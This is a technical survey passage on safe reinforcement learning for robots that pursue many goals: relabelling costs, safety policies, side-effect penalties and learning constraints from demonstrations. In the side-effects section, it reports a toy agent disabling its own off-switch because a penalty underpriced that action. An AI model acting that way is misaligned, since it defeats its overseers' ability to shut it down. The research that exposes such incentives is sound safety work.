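Expressing the cost as a function does not determine its values for goals that nobody has considered. For a new goal, the plate term needs no new information, and the speed term needs only the destination. The bedroom term seems as simple only because it assumes that a task's location determines which rooms the robot may enter, and "Look for the cat" has no location. With ten rooms and 200 tasks, someone must decide 2,000 permissions, and the 201st task adds ten more that do not follow from the first 2,000. A network trained on the existing permissions will predict these ten based on which known tasks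 the new task resembles, and its predictions may be wrong.

A cost function learned without the goal as an input averages over goals. If the householder objected to four of every five recorded entries to the bedroom, the model will learn a cost of about 0.8 for every entry, which is too low when the goal is to deliver the post and too high when the goal is to make the bed.

Changing a cost function can also mean retraining the policy, as Li and Zitnik (2025) point out in *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* about methods such as Cao and colleagues'. In these methods, the state includes the centre of each obstacle, so the policy can handle an obstacle in a new place. But the number of obstacles determines the length of the state, and an obstacle's size appears only in the cost function. A cost function for a bigger box is quick to write, but the policy needs retraining.

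### Recorded costs under a new goal

Hindsight relabelling keeps a trip's states and actions and recomputes its rewards for a goal that the robot happened to reach. With costs included, relabelling from g to g′ changes a recorded step like this:

(s, a, s′, g, r(s, a, g), c(s, a, g)) → (s, a, s′, g′, r(s, a, g′), c(s, a, g′))

If the cost is c(s, a), its entry stays the same when the goal changes, so the number can come from any source, even a householder's note that a plate was broken. If the cost is c(s, a, g), the algorithm has to recompute the entry for the new goal, and it needs a formula to do so.

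Suppose the householder supplies the cost by pressing a button when the robot goes where it shouldn't, instead of writing a formula. The robot sets out to deliver post to the study but stops in the bedroom, and the householder presses the button. If the trip is relabelled with the bedroom as its goal, entering the bedroom should cost 0, but the recorded cost is still 1. Training on this trip makes the robot reluctant to enter the bedroom even when it is supposed to make the bed. The opposite error is more dangerous. The robot enters the bedroom to make the bed, so nobody presses the button, and it then wanders on to the study. If this trip is relabelled as a delivery to the study, the recorded cost of crossing the bedroom is 0 when it should be 1.

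Correct labels solve only part of the problem. For the new goal, the cost critic learns from the target

c(s, a, g′) + γQ_C(s′, a′, g′), with a′ drawn from π(· | s′, g′)

The first term describes a step that happened. The second predicts what would follow if the policy pursued g′ from s′ onward, which it may never have done. If no recorded trip contains an action like a′ near s′, the critic is extrapolating, even when the cost doesn't depend on the goal. Reward critics extrapolate too, but a robot that follows an over-optimistic one only wastes a trip, whereas following an over-optimistic cost critic leads it to break the safety rule.

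Cao and colleagues correct their reward critic for this but not their cost critic. They sample actions that they assume the data do not support for the current goal, and train the reward critic to value them at zero, which is pessimistic because their rewards are never negative. Zero would be the most optimistic value for a cost critic, so the equivalent correction would need a high number. They also give a trip a new goal only if it ended outside the unsafe area, to reduce the number of examples that violate the constraint. This test checks only the final state, so a trip that crosses the unsafe area and leaves it can still get a new goal.

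When there are finitely many goals, an algorithm can learn about all of them from every step. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) does this with a network that outputs a value for every goal. With 512 goals in a video game, training ran only 34% slower than learning about one goal per step. The method deals with rewards, but its design would also suit goal-dependent costs if the designer could supply a cost for each of the 512 goals at every step.

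Li and Zitnik use relabelling to create examples of avoidance. Their model takes the regions to avoid as an input, alongside the goal. For each recorded path, they generate regions and store two copies: one with regions the path missed, labelled a success, and one with regions it crossed, labelled a failure. The model, a transformer that predicts the next action from the path so far, trains on both copies and is prompted to produce a success when in use. It needs no cost function, and its training data contained only random movements.

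In one test, a simulated arm had to reach a target without entering a box. It spent 4.9% of its steps inside the box when the box was the largest width used in training, and 40.9% when the box was 50% wider than that. With the best competing method, the arm spent 45.7% of its steps inside the wider box, even after the method was retrained for that width. Li and Zitnik can generate regions after a path has been taken because geometry determines whether the path crossed a box, but geometry can't determine whether the robot was allowed in the bedroom.

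### One safety policy for every goal

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, take the opposite position and define safety without reference to goals. They argue that a robot's dynamics are usually the same everywhere and do not depend on its goal, so one safety policy should work wherever the robot is sent. They compare this to hikers, who can cross unknown terrain at little risk because their skill at not falling is general.

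The method has two phases. The first trains a safety policy π_S(a | s) in simulation, where an episode can start from any state. A mistake is a state that ends the episode, such as a fall. The designer supplies a continuous function h(s) that rises as the system gets closer to a mistake and is positive only once it has made one. The policy earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends in a set of safe states, such as those near balance, and 0 elsewhere.

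One group of critics predicts the return from these rewards, which reveals how long the policy needs to get back to safety. If it arrives after T steps and stays there, the return is x = γᵀ/(1 − γ), and therefore

T = log((1 − γ)x) / log γ

With γ = 0.99, for example, a predicted return of 50 corresponds to about 69 steps. A second group of critics predicts the highest value that h will reach along the way. Because this is a maximum rather than a sum, safe steps can't offset a dangerous one. Both groups predict a distribution of outcomes, and the method uses the average of the worst 10%.

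In the second phase, the safety policy and its critics stay fixed while a goal-conditioned policy trains from scratch with hindsight relabelling. Both policies propose an action at every step, and the switching rule uses two thresholds:

- The safety policy takes over when its predicted time to get back to safety exceeds the upper threshold.
- The goal-conditioned policy regains control when the predicted time after its own proposed action falls below the lower threshold.

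The version with the best overall results also treats a predicted h above −0.1 as the maximum time, which activates the safety policy.

This design avoids the extrapolation problem described above. Cao and colleagues switch policies according to Q_C(s, a, g), which predicts where the goal-conditioned policy will go and can be wrong for an unfamiliar goal. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues use critics that predict what the safety policy will do if it takes over now, which doesn't depend on the goal. Relabelling goals therefore doesn't affect any safety estimate. An engineer can also test the safety policy before anyone has specified a goal.

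The experiments tested the method on two unstable systems, in which doing nothing leads to a mistake. In the first, a cart must balance a pole while driving to a target position, and it makes a mistake if it leaves the track or tilts the pole too far. In the second, a simulated drone must fly to target points without leaving a box or tilting too far. The experiments compared the method with a standard goal-conditioned algorithm that ignores safety.

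| | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 12 | 9 |
| Steps per run, second phase | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Most mistakes in any run | 27 | 7 |
| Goals reached | About 70%, against 98% for the standard algorithm | Almost the same as the standard algorithm, but more variable |

Some runs had no mistakes, and the standard algorithm made far more. These counts exclude any mistakes during pretraining, which took 2 million simulated steps for the cart and 2.5 million for the drone.

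The lower success rate with the cart comes partly from goals near the ends of the track, which the safety policy prevents the cart from reaching. The track ends 2.4 metres from its centre, and the outermost goals are at 2.16 metres, where h equals exactly −0.1. The results also depend on the thresholds, which in the main cart experiments were 70 steps for taking over and 30 for giving control back. Setting both to 30 eliminated mistakes in every run but left most of the goal range poorly covered, while setting both to 70 improved coverage and made safety much worse.

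The quality of pretraining had the largest effect on the number of mistakes. One of the four safety policies for the cart led to no mistakes in three runs, and the worst led to more than 25. In the main cart experiments, every mistake happened while the safety policy was in control, so the switch had come too late. In a typical failure, the critics' estimates differed widely beforehand, which suggests that the policy had received little training in those states.

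The method covers only one of the household robot's three rules, the one about plates. A mistake is a state with h(s) > 0, and h does not take the goal as an input, so entering the bedroom is a mistake either on every trip or on none. The argument from dynamics explains why the skill of avoiding a given set of states carries over between goals, but not which states belong in that set, because that depends on what people want. An engineer could give the safety policy a list of forbidden rooms as an extra input, but the policy would then depend on the goal through the list. Still, falls and collisions are among the most serious hazards for a robot, and a goal-independent safety policy suits them well.

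### Penalties for side effects

A designer who writes safety rules by hand has to think of plates, vases, carpets and everything else the robot could ruin. Research on side effects tries to derive a penalty automatically from the idea that damage usually makes other tasks harder. For example, breaking a plate hinders every later task that needs it.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call their version attainable utility preservation. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest return the agent could still obtain after taking action a. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

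Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s), where Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Like c(s, a), the penalty is a function of the state and action, but nobody has to list the hazards. The weight λ is fixed, and the formulation sets no limit on the total penalty.

Turner and colleagues tested it in five small grid worlds. The possible side effects included pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person and disabling the agent's own off-switch. An agent that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model avoided all of them, and as few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent them. They take this as evidence that the ability to pursue one objective correlates with the ability to pursue many others.

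A model-free version disabled the off-switch because the formula gives that action only a small penalty. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent remains switched on, with γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch now has a value of 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing for one step has a value of 249, because Qᵢ is calculated as if the agent pursues the auxiliary reward from then on, and it can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, even though disabling the switch instead of accepting shutdown changes the value by about 250. In general, the one-step comparison does not capture effects that take time to appear.

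In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) suppose that after the current task the agent will receive a new goal, which is to reach a randomly chosen state. The agent earns extra reward for being able to reach it, equal to γⁿ if the state is n steps away and zero if it is unreachable. This reward also gives the agent a bad incentive to stop other people from using things up. In a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eaten sushi can't be used in future tasks.

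Their remedy is to compare the agent with a baseline, such as doing nothing since the start. If the future goal is n steps from the agent's state and n′ steps from the baseline state, the reward becomes

γ^max(n, n′)

With γ = 0.95, a goal 10 steps from the baseline state is worth 0.60 if the agent is at most 10 steps from it, 0.54 if the agent is 12 steps away, and nothing if the agent has made it unreachable. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, n′, the number of steps from the baseline state to the goal, is infinite, so the agent gains nothing by saving the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this comparison with the baseline removes the incentive to interfere in environments without randomness.

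The exact method avoided both interference and side effects in the four environments small enough to run it. In the fifth, a puzzle with three boxes, it ran out of memory. An approximation using the goal-conditioned value functions of Schaul and colleagues left an average of 1.04 side effects per episode in that puzzle, compared with 3 with no penalty. The penalty therefore does not require a list of hazards, but it depends on accurate values for goals the agent has never pursued, which brings back the problem of generalising across goals.

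The choice of baseline remains disputed. Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at the current step, because a comparison with inaction since the start can lead an agent to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and put the vase back to be destroyed. Krakovna and colleagues give a counterexample in which a robot opens a door to leave the house, and the wind will break a vase if the door stays open. Once the door is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the step-by-step comparison gives the robot no incentive to close it. They prefer inaction since the start, but take the baseline policy as given and leave how to choose it to later work.

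*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) later applied a related idea to robot planning, without a baseline. It adds the estimated cost of future tasks to the cost of the present one. In a block-moving example, a short-sighted planner cleared a block into an area that the next task needed, and then had to move it again. The anticipatory planner put the block somewhere harmless at a small extra cost. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, criticise attainable utility preservation for needing optimal value functions for every auxiliary reward, offering no principled way to choose λ, and giving no guarantee about how often violations occur.

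Choosing the penalty's weight is especially difficult when one agent has many goals. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires the irreversible act of breaking eggs. A penalty that doesn't depend on the goal can allow this, because the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while a robot sent to fetch milk has no reason to break any. This works only if the penalty is neither so large that the robot won't cook nor so small that it ignores damage. In their experiments, they used the largest weight that still let the agent complete the task, searching for it separately in each environment. A designer who followed the same procedure for every goal would again have to choose a number for each one.

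These penalties also protect only the ability to do other things later. The robot can carry the post through the bedroom and leave every future task as achievable as before, so the penalty for entering is no larger than for any other room. The same is true if it rushes up to a waiting person and stops just in time.

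## What demonstrations reveal about shared constraints

Somebody had to decide 2,000 permissions for the household robot, one for each combination of ten rooms and 200 tasks. A designer could instead use inverse constraint learning, which infers an unwritten rule from recordings of experts who complete tasks without breaking it. The designer has to know what the experts were trying to achieve, such as a short path, and which moves were physically possible. If a better route was possible and the experts avoided it, that route was probably forbidden.

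Experts with different goals visit different states, so their demonstrations together cover more of the state space than one expert's. Pooling them is valid only if all the experts obeyed the same constraints.

### Two goals on a twelve-square floor

In this invented example, an expert moves up, down, left or right one square at a time and wants to take as few steps as possible. Some squares may be forbidden. The expert starts at A1, has to reach A4, and takes the route marked in the table.

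| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Start | | | Goal |
| B | Route | Route | Route | Route |
| C | | | | |

The route takes five steps. The only shorter route runs straight along row A and takes three, so at least one of A2 and A3 must be forbidden. The route doesn't show whether any cell in row C is forbidden, because the expert had no reason to take a seven-step detour through that row.

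Twelve squares allow 4,096 possible sets of forbidden squares. The six squares the expert visited must be allowed, which leaves 64 sets. The detour rules out the 16 sets in which A2 and A3 are both allowed, so 48 remain.

On a second trip, the expert goes directly from A1 to A2. A2 must be allowed, so A3 must be the forbidden square, even though it was not on the expert's route. The 16 remaining sets differ only in row C, and one trip along that row to C4 would determine which set is correct.

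### Finding a set that fits every demonstration

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm for tasks that share one unsafe region. For each demonstration, the algorithm samples routes that are better by the expert's own measure and that respect the known constraints, such as how sharply a car can turn. If the expert's route was the best one allowed, each of these better routes must enter the unsafe region somewhere. The algorithm divides space into cells, writes O(z) = 1 if cell z is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and looks for an assignment that meets two conditions:

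- Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells of each demonstration
- Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells of each better route

Usually many assignments of safe and unsafe labels to cells fit the demonstrations. To find out whether a particular cell is certainly unsafe, the algorithm marks it safe and checks whether any assignment still fits. If none does, the cell is unsafe.

A long route that is better than the demonstration is weak evidence of which cells are unsafe, because any one of its cells could be the unsafe one. Chou and colleagues therefore also sample better routes that match the demonstration except for a short stretch. If such a route differs in only one cell, that cell must be unsafe.

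A test of the idea used a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe region. Before any demonstrations, about 33.6 million unsafe sets are possible. The table shows how many remain as demonstrations with different starts and goals are added.

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the safe routes only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Using the better routes as well | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

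The last three sets differ only in whether they include one of two cells as unsafe, the other, or both. Adding goals would not distinguish them, because no task on this grid has a shorter route that crosses only one of those cells.

### What demonstrations cannot settle

Some uncertainty remains however many demonstrations are available. Chou and colleagues prove that if a robot can move at most Δx in one step, demonstrations can prove a state unsafe only if it lies within Δx of the unsafe region's boundary. To know that a state is unsafe, one must know that every other state on the route is safe, so the robot must be able to enter the unsafe state from a safe one in a single step. For example, if a robot moves at most half a metre per step, demonstrations can prove that the outer half-metre of a pond is off limits, but not the middle.

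Demonstrations also reveal more or less about the constraint depending on what the expert is optimising. If experts minimise path length, a straight stretch of a demonstration reveals nothing about what is forbidden, because no shorter path exists. The same is true when the robot's dynamics allow only one sequence of controls from the start to the goal, because the expert had no alternative to reject.

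The algorithm can fill the gaps by assuming that neighbouring cells tend to be alike. This let it recover a U-shaped region exactly in one simulation and nearly do so for a car with a limited turning rate. The cells it could prove unsafe covered much less of the region. Errors were largest with human drivers, whose routes were not the best available. For these demonstrations, the algorithm treated a route as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the human's.

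A rule about a feature of the ground can apply more widely than a rule about places, which holds for only one floor. Chou and colleagues recovered a slope limit of 0.05 for a driving robot from a single demonstration on hilly ground. That limit could apply to any goal on any hill with the same surface, but the designer had to know beforehand that slope was the relevant feature.

The grid also becomes unmanageable as the number of dimensions grows. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaces the cells with simple shapes such as boxes. If the unsafe region is a single box, a few points determine its edges, and the algorithm can classify places that nobody visited. The classification is reliable only if the algorithm uses at least as many boxes as the true region needs. Demonstrations cannot reveal that number, because part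 of the region may lie where no expert had a reason to go but where a new goal could lead a robot.

### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, use reinforcement learning to find the better routes. They know the reward r and have recordings of an expert policy π_E, but they don't know the cost function c. Writing J(π, f) for the expected sum of f under policy π, they set up a game:

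max over c and λ of min over π of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

The policy tries to beat the expert on reward minus priced cost, while the constraint player chooses the cost function under which the expert compares best. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Train a policy that earns as much reward as possible while its accumulated cost, under the current c, stays within the expert's own.
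2. Choose a new c that maximises J(π, c) − J(π_E, c), averaged over the policies trained so far, with an extra term that keeps c from changing too abruptly.

Suppose that c starts at zero everywhere on the twelve-square floor and that the only task is to reach A4. The policy goes straight through A2 and A3. If c can be at most 1 on each square, setting it to 1 on both A2 and A3 gives a gap of 2 between policy and expert, while setting it to 1 on A3 alone gives a gap of 1. The constraint player therefore forbids both squares.

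The learned constraint also tends to forbid row C. Many reinforcement learning algorithms reward some randomness, so the policy occasionally enters row C. The expert never did, so penalizing those visits widens the gap between the policy's cost and the expert's. As Kim and colleagues explain, the learned constraint ends up forbidding everything the expert did not do. This causes no trouble on the demonstrated task, where they prove that one of the learned constraints produces a policy that earns at least the expert's reward, and that its true cost exceeds the expert's by an amount that approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. But an agent with this constraint would treat every goal in row C as infeasible.

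### Sharing one constraint across tasks

With K tasks, the game becomes a sum:

max over c of min over π¹, …, πᴷ of max over λ¹, …, λᴷ of Σₖ [ J(π_Eᵏ, rᵏ − λᵏc) − J(πᵏ, rᵏ − λᵏc) ]

Each task has its own reward, policy and multiplier, but all tasks share c. The algorithm considers only cost functions under which every recorded expert has an accumulated cost of at most zero. On the twelve-square floor, with costs that can't be negative, a positive cost on A2 would put the expert who went there above zero, so the algorithm rules it out. That leaves a cost on A3 as the explanation for the first expert's detour. Each additional expert can likewise rule out costs on squares that the others had no reason to visit.

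Kim and colleagues generally let c be negative as well as positive, so a step can have a positive cost even though their limit is zero. This limit works like one that the designer absorbs into the cost function. With one task, the expert's own cost supplies the limit. A new task has no expert, and they acknowledge that it isn't clear how to set a limit for it, so they need a fixed number. They use zero, assuming that experts average at most zero under the true cost function.

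In the main experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach one of ten goals in the rightmost column of a maze from either of two starting points. The robot could walk through walls, at a cost of 1 per step, and the algorithm had to work out where the walls were from demonstrations for all ten goals, without interacting with the true maze. Within one round, its policies matched the experts in reward and violations, averaged over the tasks. After more rounds, the learned cost function approximately reproduced the maze.

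Kim and colleagues compared this with other ways to use the same recordings:

- A network trained on one goal invented walls that would have blocked more than half the tasks.
- Ten networks, each trained on one goal, did not produce a usable map, whether the researchers averaged their outputs or took the highest value in each cell.

Merging constraints estimated separately from each expert fails because each estimate rules out every state that expert didn't visit. With all the data together, the algorithm can infer that a state one expert never visited is still allowed if another expert visited it.

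The comparison supports the argument for pooling, but it does not test new goals, because the algorithm saw demonstrations for all ten. The agent also used a planner and separate controllers rather than a single goal-conditioned policy. The planner chose waypoints on a 10-by-10 grid, and the controllers, each trained to walk in one direction, moved the robot between them.

In single-task experiments, the same robot had to obey a speed limit or stay on one side of a line. When Kim and colleagues restricted the cost function to be linear in speed or position, the algorithm recovered the true rule almost exactly. They also compared it with their own version of the 2018 method. After ten rounds on the position task, their policy's accumulated cost was 134 below the expert's, while that of the adapted 2018 method was 1,958 above it. However, their version replaced the original's sampling of routes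 with a search over policies, and its integer program with a regression, so the comparison is better evidence about where to get the better routes than about the original method.

### From demonstrated goals to new ones

Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which a learned constraint should carry over to new rewards. The first would recover c completely, up to a scaling factor, but it requires as many distinct experts as there are state-action pairs. The constraint must keep each expert from earning a higher reward, and no expert's pattern of visits may be a mixture of the others'. On the twelve-square floor, with four moves per square, that would mean 48 experts. The one who walked into A2 wouldn't qualify, because no rule restricted that expert. Kim and colleagues consider full recovery too strong a goal, since a robot needs correct costs only where its tasks give it a reason to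 go.

The second condition is that the training tasks and the new tasks come from the same distribution, and that there are enough training tasks. The learned constraint then yields policies that are nearly as safe as the experts and earn nearly as much reward. The number of training tasks needed grows with the square of the episode length, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate cost functions.

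This guarantee is an average over tasks, so, like a pooled limit, it provides little assurance for rare goals and no longer holds if the mix of goals changes.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more cautious approach, which accepts only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour as safe. It needs no knowledge of the reward, and a mixture of safe policies keeps its expected cost within the limit. Kim and colleagues object that it can do very badly on a new task, because the robot only replays what experts have done. For example, no mixture of trips to bays 4 and 7 delivers anything to bay 9.

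*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on transfer. Its method describes each moment of a demonstration by the robot's speed, acceleration and readings from 16 distance sensors. It draws boxes around the values that occurred and forbids everything outside them. After training a policy, it can also drop the rules that the policy rarely broke, assuming that a rule is probably genuine if breaking it increases reward.

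Baert and colleagues learned constraints in Safety Gym's Goal task and used them to train new agents in its Push task, where the robot pushes a box to the target. They also transferred constraints from Push to Goal. The true constraint is the same in both tasks because the hazards carry the same penalty. The table gives results for the simpler of their two robots, averaged over ten runs.

| Constraint learned from | Agent trained on | Reward | True cost |
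|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Goal | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Push | Goal | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Push | Push | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Goal | Push | 0.6 | 54.5 |

The constraint from the Push task kept the robot safe in the Goal task mostly by preventing useful behavior. The constraint from the Goal task was too lenient for Push and doubled the safety cost. The demonstrations were partly to blame, since even an agent that knew the true constraint performed poorly at pushing. The Goal demonstrations already covered many goals, because the target moves to random places, but that variety wasn't enough to separate the hazards from everything else the experts happened to do.

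### When the rule depends on the goal

A second expert adds information only under the assumption that both experts obeyed the same rule. Suppose that A2 is a bedroom, which the robot may enter only when its task is in there, and that A3 is an ordinary stretch of corridor. The first expert, on the way to A4, avoids the bedroom. The second has a job in the bedroom and walks in. The recordings are the same as before, so the algorithm wrongly concludes both that A2 is open to everyone and that A3 is forbidden. A robot heading for A4 may then go through A2, down to B2 and along row B, which takes five steps, like the expert's route, but crosses the bedroom.

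Sometimes the recordings contradict each other. If the first expert had been going to A3 and had walked around A2, the detour would have proved A2 forbidden, but the second expert's visit would have proved it allowed, so no shared set of unsafe squares would fit both. When a demonstration enters a square that the algorithm had marked as certainly unsafe, Chou and colleagues discard the better route that led to the mark. This is sensible if the mark was a mistake, which is the case they had in mind. But if the square is forbidden only for some goals, discarding the route removes the only evidence of that rule. The algorithm of Kim and colleagues also favours treating squares as allowed, because it admits only cost functions under which every expert is safe. The more goals the recordings cover, the more likely it is that some expert was allowed to enter any given square.

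Chou and colleagues' formulation includes constraints that vary with the task, but the designer has to supply them. An algorithm could instead learn a cost function c(s, a, g) that takes the goal as an input. The second expert's visit would then show only that A2 is allowed when the goal is A2, and the first expert's detour would be as ambiguous as before. If the function can vary freely with the goal, each goal is a single-task problem again, and the learner tends to forbid whatever that goal's expert did not do. Pooling demonstrations helps only to the extent that the designer can say which parts of the rule are shared.

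*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes Multi-Modal ICRL, which treats the recordings as a mixture from experts who obey different sets of constraints and infers each set. This could separate people who may enter the bedroom from people who may not, but somebody would still have to say which set applies to a new goal.

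### When the rule depends on the robot

A learned constraint can also reflect the robot's dynamics. Suppose a robot has a top speed of 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop from full speed. An expert who wants to stay out of a pit will never drive towards it at full speed from less than 2 metres away. At 1.5 metres, the robot has not fallen in yet, but it can no longer stop in time. Since the expert avoids these states as consistently as the pit itself, an algorithm that sees only the demonstrations cannot distinguish them from the pit.

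*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri et al., 2025) argues that inverse constraint learning may recover the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than just the failure states. Control engineers call this larger set a backward reachable tube, and it depends on the dynamics. If the robot's brakes were twice as strong, it would stop in 1 metre and the learned constraint would be needlessly strict. If they were half as strong, it would need 4 metres, and the constraint would permit states from which the robot could no longer avoid the pit.

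This is less of a problem than it sounds for a robot with many goals, because changing the goal does not change how the robot brakes. The larger set is also useful, since a safety filter has to act before the robot enters it. The problem arises when an engineer transfers the constraint to a different robot. Baert and colleagues also tested this, using a constraint learned from a car-like robot on a simpler robot that is easier to steer. In the Goal task, the simpler robot had a true cost of 41.0 with the car's constraint, compared with 27.9 with its own. The robots' different dynamics may explain the gap, although the two sets of demonstrations also differed in other ways.

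### Preferences and human demonstrations

Demonstrations show what experts avoided but not why. An annotator who compares recorded trips can say directly which one is safer. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn a cost function from such comparisons, together with a label on each trip that says whether it was safe overall. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores:

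P(trip 1 is safer than trip 2) = σ(Ĉ₂ − Ĉ₁)

Here Ĉ is the accumulated cost that the model assigns to a trip, and σ converts any number into a probability.

Comparisons reveal which trips cost more better than they reveal how much more, and a limit on expected cost depends on the size of those differences. Suppose three trips have true costs of 0, 10 and 100. A model that scores them 0, 10 and 20 ranks them correctly but gives an average of 10, when the true average is about 37. Li and colleagues argue that this underestimate is typical, because one accident often leads to others and a few trips have very high costs. Their remedy, called a dead zone, trains the model to score unsafe trips above a positive number δ instead of just above zero.

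In the Goal task with a cost limit of 20, an agent trained with the standard model had a true cost of 27.0. An agent trained with the dead zone had a true cost of 18.5 and earned nearly the same reward, while one that knew the true cost function had a true cost of 20.7. The method depends on the choice of δ, as a value of 1 worked well but a value of 2 made the agent too cautious. Li and colleagues also assume that annotators never make mistakes.

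When annotators label a trip safe, they apply both a cost function and a limit, and they can also consider the trip's goal if they know it. The learned cost ĉ(s, a) has no goal input, so it would average labels that differ by goal. Adding a goal input would be simple, but annotators would then have to label trips for enough different goals.

Papadopoulos and Vouros's algorithm, SafeQIL, learns from demonstrations without inferring a constraint. It estimates how likely each state is to come from the demonstrations. It penalises unfamiliar states and caps the value of actions there, using the value of a similar demonstrated state, so a promising shortcut through those states can't be valued above what the expert did. Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 demonstrations by people using a keyboard for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The demonstrators had a safety cost of zero in every task.

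| Task | Human reward | SafeQIL reward | SafeQIL cost | Cost without any constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 11.4 | 5.3 | 34 | 49 |
| Circle | 24.3 | 27.1 | 29 | 392 |
| Button | 14.1 | −3.8 | 70 | 299 |
| Push | 7.5 | −0.6 | 57 | 245 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost on every task but stayed far above the human level, and it barely accomplished the last two tasks. On the Goal task, the higher-reward versions of two established methods for inferring constraints had costs of about 63, no lower than the 57 to 61 of the unconstrained algorithm they build on. SafeQIL also has a milder form of the single-task problem. It would penalize unfamiliarity when a new goal lies in a region that no demonstration covered, even if nothing there is dangerous.

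The main experiments in the two 2026 papers were not designed to test new goals. Li and colleagues' section on generalisation applies the method to driving and language models instead of transferring a learned constraint from one goal to another. In the Goal task, the agents in both papers met target positions that were absent from the training data, but those positions came from the same distribution as the training positions, and the cost of a hazard was the same for all of them.

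## Experiments that change the cost limit at test time

Standard algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning produce a policy for one cost limit, so an operator who wants a different limit has to train a new policy. Alternatively, the policy can take the limit d as an input, written π(a | s, d), which lets the operator choose d after training. The warehouse robot could then run with a limit of 2 during the day and 20 at night, when the floor is empty. If the policy also took a goal g as an input, the operator could send each goal with its own limit d(g).

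Training can't cover every possible limit, so the policy has to generalise. Suppose it was trained on limits of 20, 40 and 60. It then has to interpolate for a limit of 30 and extrapolate for limits of 10 and 70. Extrapolating downwards is dangerous, because a policy that treats 10 as if it were 20 breaks the limit. If it treats 70 as if it were 60, it still obeys the limit and only loses some reward, so extrapolating upwards carries little risk.

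### Constraint-conditioned policy optimisation

The simplest approach is to append the limit to the state and run an ordinary Lagrangian algorithm. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that this works poorly when training covers only a few limits, because the policy doesn't learn to tell them apart. Their own method, CCPO, estimates values for limits that no agent has practised by splitting each critic into two factors:

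Q(s, a | d) = ψ(s, a) · z(d)

Here ψ(s, a) is a list of features of the state and action, and z(d) is an equally long list of weights that depends only on the limit. One such critic predicts reward and another predicts cost. Schaul and colleagues factorised their table of states and goals in much the same way.

Yao and colleagues assume that each weight in z(d) is roughly a polynomial in d, so a few limits are enough to fit a curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one weight is 2 at a limit of 20, 3 at 40 and 3.5 at 60. The quadratic through these points gives about 2.6 at a limit of 30 and 1.3 at a limit of 10, although there are no data below 20 to check the curve against. Under this assumption, they prove that the error in the critics, and therefore the possible violation, shrinks as the number of practised limits grows. The proof covers limits inside an interval across which the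 practised limits are evenly spaced.

The policy then has to learn what to do at each limit. For any limit d, CCPO takes the current policy and reweights its actions:

q(a | s, d) ∝ π(a | s, d) · exp( [Q_r(s, a | d) − λ_d Q_c(s, a | d)] / η_d )

Actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost become more likely. λ_d is the Lagrange multiplier for limit d, and η_d keeps the new distribution close to the old one. Solving a small optimisation problem with the critics' predictions gives both values, so no agent has to run under limit d to find λ_d. Finally, one network learns to imitate the reweighted distributions for all the sampled limits.

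The experiments used five simulated tasks. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for running fast between two boundaries and incurs cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the safe region. The agents collected data at cost limits of 20, 40 and 60, and the tests covered every multiple of 5 from 10 to 70. The table gives averages over the ten limits not used to collect data. "Excess" is the amount by which an episode's cost exceeded the limit, or zero if the cost stayed within it.

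| Task | CCPO reward | CCPO excess | Reward with the limit added to the state | Excess with the limit added to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 699 | 0.83 | 767 | 6.29 |
| Car-Circle | 402 | 1.49 | 331 | 12.74 |
| Drone-Circle | 626 | 0.47 | 699 | 14.97 |
| Drone-Run | 456 | 0.33 | 355 | 9.96 |
| Ant-Run | 660 | 3.25 | 626 | 7.76 |

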